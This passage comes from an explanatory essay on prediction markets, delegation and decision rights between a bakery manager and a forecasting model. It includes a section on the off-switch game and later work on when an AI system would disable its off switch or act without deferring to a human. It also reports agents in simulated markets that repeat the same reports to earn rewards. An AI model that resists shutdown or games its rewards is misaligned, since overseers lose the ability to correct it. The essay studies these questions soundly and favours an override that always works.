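To settle the bets, someone has to be able to check the outcome. The bakery can check whether customers bought at least the usual number of loaves, whether or not it bakes the extra batch. A bank that refuses a loan can't find out whether the borrower would have repaid it. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) proposes paying each trader according to a later trader's estimate instead. Its guarantee requires the later trader to be honest and to have enough information of their own, and there is no such trader when the market consists of one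 manager and one model.

Traders must also not be able to cause the outcome easily. After moving the estimate to 75%, the manager is 110 points better off if loaves are left over. If a point is worth a dollar, she can make $110 by leaving a tray in the back room. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Market Is the Reward*, recommend not offering contracts that give traders a reason to cause the event. The bakery could have somebody else count the loaves, but the manager could still influence sales in other ways, such as by not putting up a sign.

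The stakes have to be large enough to matter to the manager, and the subsidy small enough to be worthwhile for the owner. If a point is worth a cent, her news earns her nine cents on average, which is hardly enough to make her go out and read the notices on the lamp posts. If a point is worth a dollar, she earns $9.20, but the rule rewards accuracy even when it doesn't change the decision. The owner gains nothing from her news that evening, because the extra batch is worth baking at any chance above 60%.

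Giving the manager a share of the profit from the extra batch would avoid this. With a 10% share, she would gain $4 if the batch sold and lose $6 if it didn't. She would have no reason to mislead the owner about whether the chance of selling it was above or below 60%, but also no reason to distinguish a 75% chance from a 90% chance.

Luck dominates the results of a few trades. On evenings like this one, the manager gains 9.2 points on average, but her result typically varies by about 48 points either way. It would take over 100 such evenings for an average gain of that size to be twice its standard error. The street closes on one day in five, so even if every closure were like this one, the owner would need well over a year of results to tell her skill from luck. The payment still gives her a reason to be honest on the first evening.

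Most everyday questions to an AI model fail several of these conditions. Someone who asks whether to accept a job will never see how the alternative would have turned out, may face the choice only once, and has nobody to subsidise a market on it. A request for help wording an apology has no outcome that both sides of a bet would accept as settling it. Questions about sales, delivery times and machine breakdowns suit prediction markets better, because they recur and have clear outcomes.

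Public prediction markets don't cover local questions such as whether one bakery will sell out, because strangers have little reason to trade on them. Radde (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center, in *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*, that trading on two large exchanges, Kalshi and Polymarket, doubled between May and July 2026, mostly because of sports.

Even where a market is feasible, talking may be better. In *Issues In Information Market Design*, Hanson writes that simple conversation would probably be ideal if people were always open and honest and believed that others were too. A manager who can type "the street is closed tomorrow" doesn't need a market to convey it. A market is more useful when she has a hunch she can't explain or needs an incentive to look for news.

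### What a stake could mean for a model

The model's account loses 160.9 points if its forecast is a 90% chance of selling out and loaves are left over. Since the model owns nothing, this loss matters only if something else depends on the account.

The account could determine how much influence the model has. If it could bet only what it had won, a model with a poor record could not move the estimate far. With several models in the market, the more accurate ones would gradually gain influence without anyone setting their weights.

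Developers could also train agents on their winnings. In the replication project, agents that made a profit stayed in the market and produced slightly altered copies of themselves, while the researchers tuned the market on past studies. Chen, Peng and colleagues point out that the market's payment rule sets the reward for agents trained this way, so a badly chosen rule can train them to behave badly. In their simulated markets, one agent supplied evidence about the outcomes. When it earned money for each report instead of for new evidence, it kept reporting the same things, and the average number of contracts settled wrongly rose from 0.80 to 2.22 per simulation.

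AI agents can trade on prediction markets with other people's money. The investing app Public now lets customers' AI agents trade on real-world events through Kalshi (Grigera Naón, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*, *Fortune*, 2026). *Prediction Arena* (2026) gave six models $10,000 each to trade with on Kalshi. When such an agent makes a bad trade, its owner loses the money.

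The bakery could likewise settle the model's account with the model's supplier, who would then have a reason to obtain the city's list of closures. On an evening like this one, the model could use the list to go straight to 75%, and the supplier's average winnings would rise by 9.2 points, exactly what the manager now earns for her news.

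## Who should make the final decision

Hayek also had a simpler remedy for dispersed knowledge, which was to leave each decision to the person who has the knowledge. In the bakery, that would give the manager the right to decide. But the model knows things she doesn't, and the owner may worry about how she will use that right.

### Moving the knowledge or moving the decision

In *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (1992), the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling built a theory of organisations on Hayek's remedy. They call knowledge specific if the cost of transferring it is high, and general if the cost is low. An organisation can pass knowledge to whoever has the right to decide, or pass the right to decide to whoever has the knowledge, and it should do whichever costs less.

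They use "transfer" to mean that the recipient understands the knowledge well enough to act on it, so buying a physics book does not by itself transfer the physics in it. By this standard, the model's 90% figure is harder to transfer than it seems, because the manager also has to find out what information it already reflects.

A fact that takes one sentence to state can also be hard to transfer, because people may not know that it matters until afterwards. To pass it on beforehand, someone would have to pass on a much larger collection of facts, most of which nobody will ever use. The closure is easy to transfer because the manager can see that it matters, but the café owner would mention the wedding only along with everything else she knows about the neighbours.

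Jensen and Meckling point out that Hayek never explained how decision rights reach the people with the knowledge. They answer that owners can sell their rights and keep the proceeds. Someone who knows a better use for an idle oven can buy it by offering more than it is worth to its owner. Owners who use an oven badly also bear the loss when its value falls.

The bakery manager can't sell her right to decide how much to bake, and the model can't buy it. The owner therefore has to assign the right and check how the manager uses it. Delegating a decision reduces mistakes due to poor information, but adds the costs of conflicting aims and of supervision. Suppose poor information costs the bakery $30 a day if the owner decides from home, $10 if the manager decides and $6 if the night baker does. Conflicting aims and supervision cost nothing, $8 and $20 respectively. The manager is then the best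 choice, at a total of $18, although the night baker is better informed. (The bakery's figures in this section are invented.)

### Asking for a report instead

The owner could keep the decision and ask the manager to report what she knows. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) shows that delegating to a better-informed person is better than asking for a report, provided that the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the delegator's uncertainty.

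Suppose the manager knows how many extra loaves customers will want tomorrow, while the owner knows only that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The owner wants to bake exactly the number customers will want. The manager hates turning customers away, so she always wants to bake ten more than that. If the manager decides, the bakery bakes ten more loaves than the owner wants.

If she reports a number instead, she has a reason to add ten to it. The owner, expecting this, will subtract ten, which gives her a reason to add twenty. She can credibly report at most whether the number is below or above 30, and the owner then bakes 15 or 65. A manager who knows that the number is exactly 30 would like 40 loaves, halfway between the two, so she gains nothing by lying. The typical error is now about 18 loaves, compared with ten under delegation. Delegation remains the better choice until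 she wants about 29 loaves too many, at which point the owner would do just as well to ignore her and always bake 50.

Dessein also finds that an owner who delegates to a manager is usually worse off keeping a veto, unless their conflict of interest is extreme. A manager who expects a veto has a reason to propose whatever the owner will accept, so her proposal reveals less of what she knows.

Whether a manager makes the decision or only advises the owner can also affect what the manager tries to find out. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* analyses an expert who chooses what to learn. An expert who will make the decision finds out which action is best for himself. If he only gives advice, the decision-maker discounts advice based on that information, so the expert may instead gather information that is equally useful to both of them.

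### When the person is informed but biased

*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) adds an algorithm's prediction, visible to everyone, to the problem of whether to delegate a decision. The owner either acts on the prediction or leaves the decision to someone who has private information but somewhat different aims. Xu proves that delegating is strictly better exactly when that person's information could lead them to choose either of two actions and the owner, knowing the same information, would agree with the choice in each case.

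With the same costs as before, the bakery's owner wants the extra batch whenever the chance of selling out is above 60%. The manager's bonus depends on how little bread she throws away, so she may want it only above some higher threshold. She also knows whether the street is closed. This changes a forecast of 90% to 75% if the street is closed and 92% if it is open, and a forecast of 70% to 44% or 75%. The table gives the owner's average gain per evening from letting her decide, compared with simply acting on the forecast:

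| The manager bakes extra above | Forecast of 90% | Forecast of 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, like the owner | $0 | +$2.60 |
| 70% | $0 | +$2.60 |
| 80% | −$1.80 | −$10.00 |

A small bias does no harm here, because the chance never falls between 60% and 70%, where the manager and the owner would disagree. But a manager with a threshold of 80% cancels batches that the owner would want.

Better information can make a biased person a worse choice of decision-maker. When the forecast is 90%, a manager with a threshold of 80% who knows nothing about the street bakes the extra batch, as the owner would want. Once she hears about closures that lower the chance below 80%, she cancels batches that would have earned $15 on average. If her news lowered the chance to 40%, the owner would again agree with her. Xu shows that an owner who can choose each time whether to delegate never loses by having a better-informed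 manager, but an owner who must always delegate may lose.

Xu concludes that rules requiring a "human in the loop" can make decisions worse, and cites Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Xu treats this as a duty to always delegate. That is stricter than the wording Xu quotes, since people can also oversee a system by stopping it when something goes wrong. Xu also assumes that the owner knows the manager's threshold and how good her information is, but a real owner would have to estimate both.

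Sometimes the owner would gain from a less informative model. Suppose the forecast is 90% on half of all evenings and 70% on the rest, and the manager's threshold is 80%. The owner does best to act on these forecasts without her, and earns $20 an evening on average. If the model instead gave 80% every evening, the manager would bake extra when the street was open (84%) but not when it was closed (57%). The owner would agree with her both times and earn an average of $20.40. But the owner gains those 40 cents by keeping useful information from the manager, and changing her bonus would be simpler.

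### The off-switch game

The bakery could also let the model act by itself unless the manager stops it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine that could disable its off switch would have a reason to leave it working. In their game, the machine aims to benefit a person but is uncertain what would benefit her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the machine off.

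Suppose the model controls the ovens. It puts a 75% chance on the extra batch being worth $40 to the manager, and a 25% chance on the batch costing her $60, because she may have promised the bakers an early finish. Its options are worth

act at once: 0.75 × $40 − 0.25 × $60 = $15

switch off: $0

wait, if she always chooses correctly: 0.75 × $40 = $30

The machine does best to wait because the manager stops the batch only when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always chooses correctly by her own aims, waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if, given what the machine knows, the action could turn out either good or bad for her. If the switch went off at random, the machine would have no such reason to wait.

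The result depends on how well the manager chooses. If she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 30 − 45*e* dollars, so acting at once is better if she is wrong more than a third of the time. If the model is 95% sure that the batch is good, acting at once is better if she is wrong more than about 7% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

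They also derive a general formula for when the machine's beliefs about the value of acting follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

Δ = σ²s − |μ|c

Here *s* is the average rate at which the person's probability of allowing the action rises with its value to her, and *c* is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting for her decision is more worthwhile when the machine is uncertain and when her choices reflect her interests. Designers can't simply make the machine as uncertain as possible, because one that is far less confident than its information warrants is of little use.

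### Objections to the off-switch game

The manager knows her own aims better than the model does, but in the game she also has all the model's other information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants an AI system to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI system knows which version its program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program is worth:

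| | Program for 1.0 | Program for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI system always asks first, the person does best to say yes only when her computer runs 2.0, and the average gain is 1. If the system runs the program for 1.0 without asking, and asks only about the program for 2.0, the average gain is 1.75. Always deferring to the person therefore isn't the best policy, even though she is perfectly rational and shares the system's goal.

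In this example, the AI system can't tell her which program it has. If it could, she would know everything relevant, and the average gain would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that a party who knows everything the other knows can decide alone without any loss, and that the same is true if one party can tell the other everything it has observed. When neither condition holds, the effects of adding information or communication are hard to predict. If the person gets more information, or the two can exchange short messages, the AI system can end up deferring less under the best policy.

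The result suggests that either the bakery manager or the model can make the final decision, provided that whichever decides has all the relevant information the other has. This favours the manager, because typing in a hunch is harder than reading a probability and a list of inputs. But the proof assumes perfect reasoning, and the evidence on overrides shows that people often combine a model's advice with their own knowledge badly.

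Others doubt that uncertainty would make a machine defer. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that an AI agent might not value learning, or might value it and still not learn people's actual preferences. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the person isn't fully rational, uncertainty is necessary for the machine to leave its off switch alone, though it may not be enough.

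*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes the more practical objection that an off switch is a last resort for when something has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the machine having flawless beliefs and goals. The paper recommends a small, verified module that can override the machine's actions. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead proposes a small set of goals that guarantee the machine's deference in an adapted version of Garber and colleagues' game. The ovens should have a stop button that works even when the model is highly confident, no matter who decides how much to bake on ordinary evenings.

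### Local ownership or central control

If the bakery belongs to a chain, head office could also make the decision. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, ask how very capable AI would change the balance between local managers and head office. In their model, two shop managers and a head office each put in effort that no contract can specify, such as getting to know a neighbourhood's tastes. They later divide the proceeds according to what each adds to the groups they could form. What each adds depends on who owns the shops, so ownership affects how much effort they make.

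The model uses two main quantities:

- λ, the gain from coordination, is the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more productive when head office directs both shops together. It is at least 1.
- α, local autonomy, is how productive her effort is when she runs her shop alone, as a share of its productivity when she works with head office. It lies between 0 and 1.

At first, nobody can transfer a manager's local knowledge, and a shop is useless without it. If head office owns both shops, it still can't use the second without its manager, so owning that shop adds nothing to what head office and the first manager can do together. Central ownership weakens the managers' incentives without strengthening head office's, so the managers should own their shops, which restates Hayek's argument in terms of ownership.

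If AI makes the knowledge transferable, head office can own the knowledge along with the shops. Central ownership is then better whenever

λ > 1 + 3α

Suppose that an extra hour spent learning about customers adds $60 to what a manager and head office can earn together with her shop. With α at 0.2, it adds $12 to what she can earn alone. Under the model's rule for dividing the proceeds, a manager who owns her shop gets a sixth of the first amount and half of the second:

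$60 ÷ 6 + $12 ÷ 2 = $16

If head office owns both shops, she has no shop to fall back on, but coordination multiplies the first amount by λ:

λ × $60 ÷ 6 = $10λ

She also gets a third of what the hour adds when everyone works together, which is the same in both cases. If λ is 1.8, she gets $18 under central ownership, so she has more reason to learn about her customers than if she owned the shop. The formula gives the same threshold, 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6.

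If λ is only 1.5, she gets $15 and has less reason to learn. Central ownership may still be better because it gives head office more reason to invest, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Head office must also be able to process all the information. If there are N similar shops and it can handle only K of them, the condition becomes

λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))

With ten shops and α at 0.2, λ has to exceed 2.49 if head office can handle five shops, but only 1.24 if it can handle all ten. With λ at 1.8, head office has to handle at least seven. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect AI to raise this capacity, K, because models can take in more text at once, work faster and look up facts in very large databases.

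### Evidence for centralisation, and Goldfarb's reply

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's clearest example is Mrs. Fields, a chain of cookie shops whose business is close to the bakery's. In the 1980s, the company used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, when to bake, whether to call in more staff and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder, Debbi Fields, said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its shops to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock.

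Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also report that the four largest American retailers' share of the market rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This is weaker evidence, because a large chain can still leave decisions to its shop managers, and chains also grow for reasons unrelated to computers. Most of the rise also came before modern AI, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig caution that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

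Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several reasons why decisions might stay local. People still read faces and handle objects better than machines do in some settings, and models do worse in rare situations where they have little data. Laws may require a human decision, or people may prefer one. Local decisions may also be better in turbulent times. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, but a preference for human decisions may not depend on what machines can do.

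In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb questions where the model places tacit knowledge. He points out that a franchise's headquarters has much of it, for example about marketing and supply chains, while manuals already spell out many of the local decisions. If AI makes headquarters' knowledge transferable, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without belonging to a chain. He also expects AI to spread quickly, and cites a finding that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. He doesn't assume that decentralisation would be good, since it could also give more people access to dangerous tools.

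Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that knowledge can flow outwards from the centre, but argue that central control would still have the advantage where shops depend heavily on one another. Decades earlier, Jensen and Meckling described knowledge flowing both to and from the centre. They also cite Mrs. Fields, but add the example of J.C. Penney, a department store chain that used satellite television to show goods to its local managers so that they could choose what to stock.

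An independent bakery with a good forecasting model fits Goldfarb's account, because the model gives the shop the kind of analysis that once required a head office, and the manager can use it without giving up the decision. But if a chain runs the model and collects what its managers type in, it can bring their knowledge to headquarters. Who decides therefore depends on who controls the model and the records, as well as on the technology.

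### Who will keep gathering local knowledge

If the model's advice becomes good enough, the manager may stop gathering local information, such as the notices on the lamp posts. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) studies what happens when many people make this choice over several generations. The problem resembles the Grossman–Stiglitz paradox, in which nobody has a reason to gather information if prices already reveal all of it.

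In this model, people need general knowledge, such as how diseases work, and knowledge of their own context, such as a particular patient's symptoms. The second kind is useless without the first. A person who makes an effort to learn about their own case also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares. For instance, a programmer who fixes an unusual fault can post the solution online. But each person's contribution is so small that they ignore its benefit to others when deciding how much effort to make.

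AI gives people advice about their own context, so they put in less effort. At first they are better off, because they get good advice with less work. But they also contribute less to the community's general knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes.

Write X for the precision of general knowledge (one divided by the variance of its error), *c* for what the current generation's effort adds and Σ² for how much the world changes before the next generation. Then

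1 ÷ next X = 1 ÷ (X + c) + Σ²

If Σ² is 0.1 and effort adds 5, an X of 5 stays at 5. If AI halves what effort adds, X drops to 4.3 in the next generation and eventually settles at 3.9. X falls further in the full model because people make even less effort when poor general knowledge makes learning about their own case less useful.

Whether general knowledge can collapse completely depends on how strongly effort responds to its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the threshold is an elasticity of 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by about 4%. When general knowledge is already very low, halving it cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. With an elasticity of 6, people would cut their effort to an eighth, so general knowledge would keep shrinking.

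When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI lowers the long-run level of general knowledge but doesn't make it collapse. When the elasticity is above 4 and the AI's accuracy is below a threshold, a community that starts with enough general knowledge can keep it, while one that starts with too little loses it all. If the accuracy is above that threshold, the community loses all its general knowledge, however much it starts with.

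Under a further technical assumption, long-run welfare rises with the accuracy of AI up to a point and then falls. Better ways of sharing general knowledge always help. For a community at risk of collapse, Acemoglu and colleagues derive a policy that, if necessary, withholds AI advice until general knowledge has recovered, and then limits the advice's accuracy. They judge the policy by average welfare over an unlimited future, which gives no weight to any temporary period. Patients who received worse advice during the recovery would have good reason to object.

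Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis purely theoretical. They cite evidence that activity on the programming forum Stack Overflow fell as people turned to AI, with a similar decline on Wikipedia where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This evidence supports the claim that AI can reduce contributions to shared knowledge, but it doesn't show that effort anywhere has an elasticity above 4. People could also be moving the same questions from a public forum to private chats without learning less.

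The basic model of Acemoglu and colleagues assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. When they instead assume that AI produces some new general knowledge by itself, the stock of general knowledge no longer falls to zero, though more accurate personal advice still lowers it. The danger of losing general knowledge is smallest in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. It also shrinks if people can contribute to general knowledge with very little effort, or if AI greatly improves how people share what they learn.

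The model also assumes that AI can learn about a person's context without that person's help. It can't do so for a street closure that no record mentions. As long as the AI's forecast depends on what the manager types in, better software doesn't replace her walk past the lamp posts. The risk of missing a closure grows when the bakery connects the AI to the city's list of closures. The list is usually complete, so she may stop looking, and then nobody will notice when the gas company digs up the road without telling the city. The bakery could pay her a small reward for each fact she enters that proves true and isn't in the records.
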